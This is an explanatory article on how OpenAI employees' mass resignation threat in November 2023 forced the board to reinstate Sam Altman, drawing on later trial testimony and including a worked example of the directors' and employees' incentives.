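# Collective Employee Leverage at Frontier AI Labs since the November 2023 OpenAI Letter

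## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Monday nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the directors stepped down and brought him back. By Wednesday OpenAI had announced his return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

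The episode is still the clearest case of employees reversing a decision by the people with legal authority over a frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). Staff at these companies have since tried to influence military contracts, regulation and the speed of development.

Collective leverage is employees' power to change a company's decision by acting together, chiefly by threatening to leave in large numbers. A company can replace one engineer who quits, but it may have little left to run if its whole research staff does. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, credits Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return. Employees' leverage depends partly on their outside option, which is the best alternative they have if no agreement is reached. For a researcher,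 a job offer from a rival lab is a good outside option.

Employees can use this power for different ends. Staff who refuse to release a model until testers have finished with it are pursuing a safety goal, reducing harm from AI. Staff who insist that a planned sale of their shares go ahead are pursuing a commercial goal, either money or the company's success. Staff who demand that a dismissed boss return are pursuing a loyalty goal, keeping particular leaders or colleagues. One letter can serve all three goals, and two people may sign it for different reasons.

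### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they set up a company that could take investment but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Employees also received equity with a capped return. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.

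So the directors answered to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," OpenAI wrote in its charter, a line that Fortune (2023) highlighted during the crisis. (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest.) This was consistent with ordinary nonprofit law. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explained that directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its charitable mission, even a vague one. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner (2024) thought that OpenAI's structure and its public statements about the mission may have complicated the board's duty of loyalty in dismissing Altman.

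In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company. They were Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. But the company's 2019 rule allowed a minority of directors to hold a stake, though only those without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Sutskever held a stake, and Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, reported from court exhibits that his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, was worth about $4 billion.

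Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and so no vote on who ran the company. Accounts differ on what it had bought. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an account of the company's legal structure, describes Microsoft as minority owner of a subsidiary in which OpenAI's capped-profit partnership held the majority. Microsoft, which was drawing interest from competition regulators, argued that it owned no traditional stake. Fortune (2023) reported that December that Microsoft had instead secured almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a fixed cap. Musk's lawyers later described the terms of the largest investment, $10 billion in 2023, as 49% of profits, with a cap that started at six times the investment and rose by 20% a year.

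### From the vote to the settlement

Much of what the public knows about that week comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026 (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but it was not asked to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. During the case, most of the people involved testified under oath and their text messages became public. This evidence is better than the anonymous briefings of the time, although the witnesses were recalling events two or more years old, and several had money or a reputation at stake.

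Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in quick succession, leaving six. At the request of the independent directors (most likely D'Angelo, he thought), he wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

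On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Field (2026) describes the document from the trial exhibits in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Four votes out of six were enough because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting.

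The directors told Altman he was being removed on a video call around noon on Friday, minutes before they published the news. He testified that they said only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered his testimony live, report that he also described warning the directors that a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had one minute's notice. The directors wrote in the announcement that Brockman would give up the chair and keep his job, but he quit the same day. Three senior researchers also quit, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed that evening. The board now consisted of the four people who had signed.

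By Saturday, directors were talking to Altman by phone about his return. He testified that he was still very angry but willing to come back under different conditions. Meanwhile, according to McCauley's testimony, she and her colleagues were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Her account of those calls, reported by Piedmont Exedra, is secondhand.

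The directors also briefly considered a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. OpenAI had written in 2019 that it would merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over the leadership and that he was very unhappy about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Toner disputed this account in a public reply that Marketing AI Institute quoted, writing that she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen and that she did not remember the other directors favoring a merger.

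By then, executives and directors were arguing about what the mission required. Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, and putting it "even more directly than that". Her remark at least made sense under OpenAI's 2019 documents, because the directors' duty was to the mission and the company was a means to it. It must have sounded different to employees. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

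The talks failed on Sunday 19 November. D'Angelo was trying to get his fellow directors to agree on a new board, but Altman and Nadella told him that his proposal did not work. The directors then issued a statement that they stood by their decision. Murati, their interim chief executive, was by then working for Altman's return, and she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Around half past two, by Field's account, he asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction. She replied that the direction was very bad, that the directors had taken her through all the reasons why he could not be chief executive, and that they wanted someone new in place that night. Altman asked why, then, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

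Nadella immediately announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. The company also told OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them, so employees threatening to resign had somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November, the employees sent the board their letter, which Sutskever had also signed.

Sutskever's change of side left three directors opposed by almost the whole company. He testified in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He had also misjudged the staff. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Early that Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to having the board resign, citing Sutskever's signature. A little later, she asked Nadella to publicly support the whole team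 because she was worried about losing researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Elon Musk).

The remaining three directors held out through Monday. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) described venture capital investors coming out in support of the employees. Shear, the directors' second appointee, also turned against them, threatening to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is Out In*. The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported the company's announcement the next day. Shear had been interim CEO for about two days.

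### The letter and its signatures

The signers wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from his seat had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith, in a passage that Wired printed in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and of never producing evidence for their allegations, as PYMNTS summarized. They also threw Toner's remark about the mission back at her. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the closing lines, which hold the actual demands:

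- that all current directors resign;
- that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" (Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Hurd, a former congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year);
- that it reinstate Altman and Brockman.

Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. That wording left the decision open, but in the next sentence they committed to taking this step "imminently".

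Every demand in the letter concerned who would run OpenAI. The signers appealed to the mission several times, but they asked for no safety measures and nothing about pay or shares. Judged by its demands alone, the letter had a loyalty goal, but we can't tell from the text what the signers privately wanted.

Murati was the first to sign the letter, although it later emerged that most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from her. The signers complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to stay in the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she never told her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to that decision. Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it, and in the overnight messages he asked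 Murati whether it was time to send it. She wrongly predicted that it would make no difference, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's hand on AGI.

Reports of the number of signatures differ, mostly because reporters counted at different hours while people were still signing. OODA Loop gave 505 on Monday. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* and FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt* used about the same early version of the letter. The FOX Business article put the workforce at "roughly 770", so about two thirds had signed by then. The Irish Times, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. Other reports give 745, and Field, writing in 2026, gives more than 750. The high figures rely on what insiders told reporters, and the size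 of the workforce was itself approximate, so the final count is uncertain by a few names, though the difference matters little.

### The directors' reasons

The 2023 board publicly gave one reason for dismissing Altman. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published on 17 November, the directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. They described a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of his lack of candor. In their statement that Sunday, which added little, they wrote that his behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and that dismissing him was the only way to defend the mission.

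The examples came out under oath. In her deposition, extracts of which Heath published, McCauley agreed that six incidents had counted with the board:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his statement that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model;
- his failure to disclose the release of a GPT-4 test in India without a review by the joint safety board;
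- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release;
- his misreporting McCauley herself as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board;
- his claim that the legal department had told him a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no safety board review.

The lawyer had already described the incidents in the questions McCauley was answering, so the wording is largely the lawyer's. Four of the six incidents relate to safety review or safety expertise, which employees reading the announcement in November 2023 had no way of knowing.

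Toner's deposition described some of the board politics behind this. The directors had discussed several AI safety researchers as possible colleagues, but Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, and she said he contributed significantly to the deadlock. In April 2023 he had suggested that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, but Toner thought the conflict fell outside the criteria the board had agreed on. She came to suspect that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove an active director. The directors also learned indirectly that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in the company. At the trial, the former directors described all this as a pattern concerning his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies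 About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Sutskever's memo was blunter, accusing Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that much of the content came from Murati alone and that he had not checked it with the people concerned because that had not occurred to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the subject of the last of McCauley's six incidents, had gone through the safety board. At the time he thought he knew, from secondhand information, whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there, but he now realized he had not known. He called the process that led to the removal rushed and attributed that to the board's inexperience. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, however, he answered no.

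Murati also stood by her criticisms. In recorded testimony, she described Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she said her concerns were entirely about management, which is very different from McCauley's list. Microsoft's executives had another explanation by the Sunday morning of the crisis. Scott wrote in an email to Nadella and others that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss, over a variety of issues (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026, from the court record).

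Altman denies the central charge. According to KVIA, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of misunderstandings. He also told the court that he had held the start-up fund position temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received any money from it.

### What the signers obtained

The settlement gave the employees most of what they had asked for in their letter, but fell short on several points. Altman and Taylor set out the terms to staff on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

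| Demand in the letter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor joined as chair, with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; Hurd did not join |
| Reinstate Altman | He returned as chief executive, without a seat on the board |
| Reinstate Brockman | He returned to the company's leadership, also without a seat |

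Two further terms were not in the letter. The new board promised an independent review of the events, overseen by Taylor and Summers, and by 8 December they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal a minute before the public, got a non-voting observer on the board.

The 2023 board thus did not concede everything. One of its members stayed, Altman and Brockman lost their board votes, and an outside party would review Altman's conduct. The departing directors disagree about how independent the new ones were. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor himself had said their long acquaintance might be a problem. Sutskever, asked about the independence of Taylor and Summers, said he had no reason to doubt either.

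No mass resignation took place. Pachocki and the two researchers who had left with him came back, and Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the review found that his conduct did not require his removal. As of 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him and D'Angelo as directors, along with Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers the board had considered before the dismissal.

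## Why did the threat to resign defeat the board?

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but four days later they gave way to employees who had no vote. Nearly all the people who knew how to build the company's next model were threatening to leave, and the board had no legal authority to keep them. Its authority covered what the company owned, such as its name, money, contracts and trained models.

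### Skills that a company cannot own

Economists used to explain power inside a firm mainly by ownership. Whoever owns the machines can shut out a worker who refuses to cooperate, and most workers produce less without the machines. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (1998) argued that power also comes from access, meaning the ability to use or work with a critical resource. Access gives an employee no legal rights over the resource, but she can build her skills around it until the firm depends on her. The firm can't own those skills, and she is free to take them elsewhere.

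In a later essay, *The Governance of the New Enterprise* (2000), Rajan and Zingales discuss the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994 a group of its shareholders blocked a generous pay package for the chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left with several senior colleagues and founded a rival agency, which soon took some of Saatchi & Saatchi's most important clients. The shareholders kept their shares, but the shares were worth less without him.

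California law gives employees more leverage. Many American employers have staff sign non-compete agreements, in which they promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids almost all of these promises, with the main exception being for people who sell a business. OpenAI is in San Francisco, so its directors could not realistically ask a court to stop the researchers from joining a competitor.

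The law still protected trade secrets, so researchers who quit could take their experience with them but not OpenAI's code or its models' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). They would also have needed vast amounts of computing power. At almost any new employer, replacing the code and weights and securing that computing power would have taken many months.

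Employees who moved to Microsoft would have had much less to rebuild. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, excerpted by Heath, the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI developed before or during its term, except AGI. It also let Microsoft place up to 20 employees at OpenAI. OpenAI already ran on Microsoft's machines, including supercomputers that Microsoft had built specially for it, according to Nadella's testimony as reported by Piedmont Exedra.

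Nadella made the same point at the time, telling the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was below OpenAI, above it and around it. He later testified that "below" meant computing, "around" meant the interface through which customers reach the models, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that he was trying to reassure people who wondered whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director called by Musk's side, took the remark to mean complete control and found it "terrifying", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Either way, Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI if it had OpenAI's people.

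### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft started preparing to hire OpenAI staff within a day of Altman's dismissal. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit and found that Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to say he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office in Washington opened on Monday.

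Microsoft also estimated the cost of hiring everyone. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that it was roughly $25 billion, almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI itself. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though their stakes were very unequal. Heath describes a text to Altman and Nadella in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. According to GeekWire, the $25 billion would have matched pay and *unvested* equity, meaning shares that employees had not yet earned. The two accounts don't quite agree, so it is unclear exactly what Microsoft was prepared to buy.

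Nadella said in his deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if they had all gone to competitors. At the trial he said, "We wanted to hang on to the band," and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he feared they would join a new company under Altman and Brockman or take jobs at Google or Musk's xAI. He had reason to worry, because Marc Benioff, who ran Salesforce, was publicly inviting the staff to send him their CVs and promising to match their pay, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023).

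Employees appear to have threatened to resign before Microsoft offered them jobs, and the offer then strengthened their threat. In *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Nadella says that employees were already planning to quit in large numbers and that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". An email that Microsoft's Kevin Scott sent that weekend supports this account, describing a "whole horde" of employees who had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. By Monday, the signers could write in their letter, which Gulf News printed, that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees".

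Microsoft's promise would cost it almost nothing if the board gave in, because it would have to pay the $25 billion only if the board refused and the staff left.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the offer changed the directors' position. Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves the mission. OpenAI with a new chief executive and its full staff scores 100, and an outcome where the company vanishes and nobody continues its work scores 0.

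Research teams depend on one another, so losing a third of the staff reduces the lab's value by more than a third. If nearly everyone leaves, the directors keep a famous name and some models that nobody is there to improve. If those employees all go to Microsoft, the same research continues with no nonprofit in charge, which the directors consider harmful. The right-hand column subtracts up to 45 points for this harm.

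| Staff who leave | Score if they scatter | Score if they regroup at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| A few (5%) | 95 | 93 |
| A third | 60 | 45 |
| Nearly all | 5 | −40 |

The directors compare these scores with the score for taking Altman back. Moderate directors might think that OpenAI under a chief executive they can't supervise is worth half as much, and so score it 50. They hold firm if a few people leave, or if a third leave and scatter. They give in if nearly everyone leaves, wherever the staff go, or if a third leave and regroup at Microsoft.

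Hard-line directors think OpenAI under Altman would be slightly worse than no OpenAI at all, and score his return at −10. They would let the whole staff quit rather than take him back, because they score a mass resignation at 5. They give in only when the alternative is that nearly everyone leaves and regroups at Microsoft, which they score at −40.

The directors also had to guess whether the staff meant it. Let *q* be the chance that a refusal sends nearly everyone to Microsoft, and suppose that otherwise everyone stays. Refusing is then worth 100(1 − *q*) − 40*q*, or 100 − 140*q*. Moderate directors should give in once *q* is above about 36%, so they may concede even when the threat is probably a bluff. Hard-line directors should give in only once *q* is above about 79%.

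If the board refuses, each employee must decide whether to carry out her threat. Suppose a typical employee rates staying at OpenAI under the board's choice of chief executive at 4, and taking a job elsewhere, with her equity lost and her team scattered, at 2. Then she stays, and her threat was empty. If Microsoft keeps the team together and makes up the lost equity, she rates leaving at 7 and goes. If she thinks Microsoft will keep its promise with probability *p*, and that otherwise she ends up with 2, leaving is worth 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so she leaves as long as *p* is above 40%.

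Her score for staying also depends on how many colleagues she expects to stay. If she expects to be one of the last thirty, she might score staying at 1 and leave regardless of what she thinks of Microsoft. A letter with hundreds of names therefore makes each signer's threat more believable, because it leads the signers to expect fewer colleagues to remain.

### Did the directors care if everyone quit?

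Some evidence suggests that the real directors were hard-liners. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Toner reportedly told the executives that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. If both statements were accurate, the threat to resign should have failed.

The evidence that the directors did not mind losing the staff is weaker than it sounds. Murati was guessing, in the middle of the night, how the directors would react to a letter they had not yet received, and she was writing to Altman, whom she wanted back. Toner's remark comes from the employees' letter and from Sutskever, who gave only the gist of it. Calling an outcome consistent with the mission means that the directors are allowed to accept it, not that they prefer it. Directors who did not mind losing the staff would also have had little reason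 to spend the weekend discussing Altman's return, or to talk to Anthropic.

The merger with Anthropic would have given the board an outside option of its own, because Anthropic's experienced researchers and executives could have run a lab if OpenAI's staff had walked out. Several of them had worked at OpenAI. The directors discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI, and Toner testified that she thought the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto. Sutskever recalled a call with Anthropic's leadership, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. According to The Information's report on his deposition, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement".

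Sutskever did not know which practical obstacles ended the talks. Microsoft may have been one of them. GeekWire cites an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, under which "Major Decisions", including any merger, needed approval from limited partners who had together contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. No witness has said that this requirement stopped the merger, but Microsoft is unlikely to have welcomed a rival's executives running its largest AI investment. After the talks ended, the directors had nobody to replace the employees.

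The best evidence on why the directors gave way is Toner's own testimony. She said that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it also "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her reasoning closely matches the bottom-right cell of the table. A director could accept the end of OpenAI for the sake of the mission, but the mission would gain nothing from it if the staff moved to Microsoft.

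OpenAI's mission might even have suffered if the staff had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft's license excluded AGI, and OpenAI's charter bound everyone who worked at OpenAI. Neither limit would have applied to a model that Microsoft employees built in a Microsoft subsidiary. The nonprofit would have kept only a few loyal staff, while the most capable group of researchers in the field worked for a company whose duty, as Nadella said in court, was to its shareholders.

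Toner was speaking about two years later and had a reason to describe the board's defeat as a decision made for the mission. She was also only one of four directors. Still, hers is the only explanation that accounts for both why the board could contemplate the company's ruin and why it gave in.

### Sutskever and the executives

Other accounts of the defeat put more weight on people at the top of the company. Sutskever's change of side was the most dramatic event of that Monday, and Murati thought it had nearly defeated the board. But it changed little legally, because three of the four remaining directors, a majority, still opposed Altman's return. They held out for nearly two more days after Sutskever signed the employees' letter.

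Sutskever did matter in other ways. He was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he led its research. With his support, the directors could hope to keep a core of scientists and rebuild around it. But his defection was largely a result of the employees' threat to leave, so it can't also count as a separate cause of the same size. At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate attempt to keep the company from collapsing, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

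The executives' role is harder to discount. Directors meet a few times a year and rely on managers to carry out their decisions, which OpenAI's managers would not do. Murati wrote to Nadella that she was not putting her name on the directors' Sunday statement, and told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". According to Field, she also told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. The executives then negotiated with the board on Altman's behalf. One of them, Anna Makanju, wrote in a message to staff quoted by the Irish Times that they were going over "mutually acceptable options" and had a plan.

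Toner thinks Murati could have turned the staff in the board's favor. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", not realizing "that she was the wind". Some employees might have hesitated if Murati, the interim chief executive, had said on Friday afternoon that she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. But she had no way to keep people who wanted to follow Altman and Brockman. Murati herself testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson and colleagues.

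### Investors without votes

Investors wanted Altman back but could not vote for it. At the trial, a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations for the new board. He answered "None", The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft controlled the computing OpenAI ran on, so it could have made life difficult for a board that had fallen out with it. "There is no OpenAI without Microsoft leaning in," Nadella said that week, as quoted by Hetzner. But Microsoft had $13 billion at stake and many customers who used OpenAI's models, so cutting off OpenAI would have hurt Microsoft too.

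The venture investors had a subtler means of pressure. Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet sent the money. Fortune judged that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. That made staying at OpenAI under the board's chief executive much less attractive to employees, which lowers the 4 in the example. It could not force the directors to do anything, since their duty was to the mission, so the investors' influence, like Microsoft's, reached the board mostly through the staff.

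### The cost of saying nothing

The directors' refusal to explain themselves affected how many people were ready to leave, though it did not weaken the board's legal position. Employees had heard the accusation about candor, but not that it partly concerned safety reviews. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and Toner's answers under questioning partly supported this. According to Field and Lopatto, Toner acknowledged that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side, looked at their personnel files, or asked any investor or customer for a view.

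Microsoft never got a clear explanation either. Nadella wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or some other serious misconduct, but he suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding. If he had seen proof of grave wrongdoing, he would have found it much harder to offer Altman a division of his own within two days of the firing.

A fuller statement on the Friday might have split the staff. In the example, a split moves the directors from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, where hard-liners hold firm and moderates may too. But it is doubtful how far a fuller statement would have moved them, because Sutskever and Murati knew more about the complaints than any other employees and both signed the letter. They signed because they thought losing the company would be worse, without having decided that the complaints were false. Many of their colleagues would presumably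 have reasoned the same way, although some who cared most about safety might not have.

### Was the threat credible?

A threat is credible if the other side believes the people making it will carry it out. A few weeks after the crisis, some OpenAI employees told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft, which they thought was slow and bureaucratic, and that they feared losing money. "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," said a former employee still in touch with the staff, as relayed in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Wccftech, drawing on the same interviews, described employees as relieved that they did not have to move.

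Employees' dislike of Microsoft does not settle whether they would have left. An employee may much prefer OpenAI with Altman to Microsoft with Altman, and still prefer Microsoft to a half-empty OpenAI without him. If the board had refused, her decision would have depended on that second preference, and she could be relieved to have avoided the decision whichever way she would have gone. The sources are also weak, because the person who spoke of a bluff had already left the company and the interviews cover a handful of people out of more than 700.

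DailyAI reports that, according to insiders, employees were ready to leave but planned to look for jobs at other AI start-ups. If so, they were bluffing only about where they would go. The difference matters little to moderate directors, since OpenAI is ruined either way, but it matters a lot to hard-line directors. If the staff had scattered among a dozen companies, no single company would have inherited the whole team along with a license to OpenAI's technology. A determined board may therefore have been able to accept the employees' real plan, though not the one they threatened.

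The directors could not see that on Monday 20 November. They saw that Brockman and three senior researchers had already resigned, that more than 700 people had signed the letter by that evening (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*), and that Microsoft had money, computers and a legal right to OpenAI's technology. Observers at the time took the move to Microsoft seriously. SemiAnalysis guessed that Microsoft would replace the employees' equity with Microsoft shares, and that people who had been at OpenAI for several years would get packages of more than $10 million.

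The threat to resign was credible enough to defeat the board, even though it is very unlikely that all of the signers would have left. Some would have waited to see whether Microsoft put its promise in writing, and visas, families and inertia keep people in jobs they have threatened to leave. But the directors did not need to expect everyone to go, because even half of the staff could have rebuilt the work at Microsoft with Altman, Brockman and much of the research leadership there.

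### Employees and their allies

The employees were indispensable to the board's defeat because nobody else could have made the company worthless to the directors. If the employees had been indifferent to the dismissal, as Sutskever had expected, the directors could have survived the consequences. Microsoft would have hired Altman, Brockman and a few friends, and investors would have complained, but Shear would have run OpenAI with most of its staff and Microsoft would have kept selling OpenAI's models.

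Without Microsoft's offer, the outcome is less certain. Employees had begun threatening to resign before Nadella announced anything, rival firms wanted to hire them, and Sutskever changed sides because he feared OpenAI would collapse, whoever might benefit. A more moderate board would probably still have given in, but this one might not have. Fewer employees would have signed a letter that offered them nowhere to go, and the three remaining directors could have reasoned that the mission justified letting the staff scatter. Toner's testimony suggests that Microsoft's offer took that argument away.

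The employees had less influence over the choice of new directors. They had asked for independent directors and suggested two names, but other people worked out the final list. GeekWire's documents include a text thread from Tuesday 21 November in which Altman went through candidates with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella answered one name with "No", and Scott answered another with "Strong strong no". Nadella testified that he opposed Diane Greene because of her ties to Google, and Bing Gordon because of his ties to Amazon. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

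Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people for the board in these exchanges, but none of its preferred candidates joined at first. Smith thought Larry Summers "too risky" because Summers would have a say in Altman's future, but Altman accepted him anyway. The outgoing directors still had to appoint their successors, and they used their remaining bargaining power to keep D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it. They had this power because Altman and Nadella both wanted OpenAI intact and would have lost a great deal if everyone had moved to Microsoft. Altman wrote to the Microsoft executives about the terms, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether they could accept them.

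## Why did almost everyone sign?

When Helen Toner criticized Altman on a podcast in May 2024, OpenAI's new board chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that "over 95 percent of employees" had asked for Altman's return (Lawler, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*). His figure was right, but it does not show that 95% of the staff agreed about Altman. Two of the most senior signers, Sutskever and Murati, had supplied most of the evidence against him.

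Sutskever's reasons are better documented than almost anyone's, because lawyers questioned him about them under oath. He had voted for the dismissal, but he signed because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend, although he held a very large stake. We can therefore infer very little from his signature about whether he trusted OpenAI's chief executive.

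### Who wrote the letter

There are few detailed accounts of how the letter was drafted. Interviews with staff that December suggest that a group of longtime employees drafted it. They had the most standing in the company and the most money at stake. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote on the Monday that she understood a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. She was Fortune's editor-in-chief and presumably well connected, but she named neither the firm nor her source. Both accounts could be true, since an investor may have helped with a text that employees started. Any investor that helped had a commercial interest in Altman's return, whatever the employees wanted.

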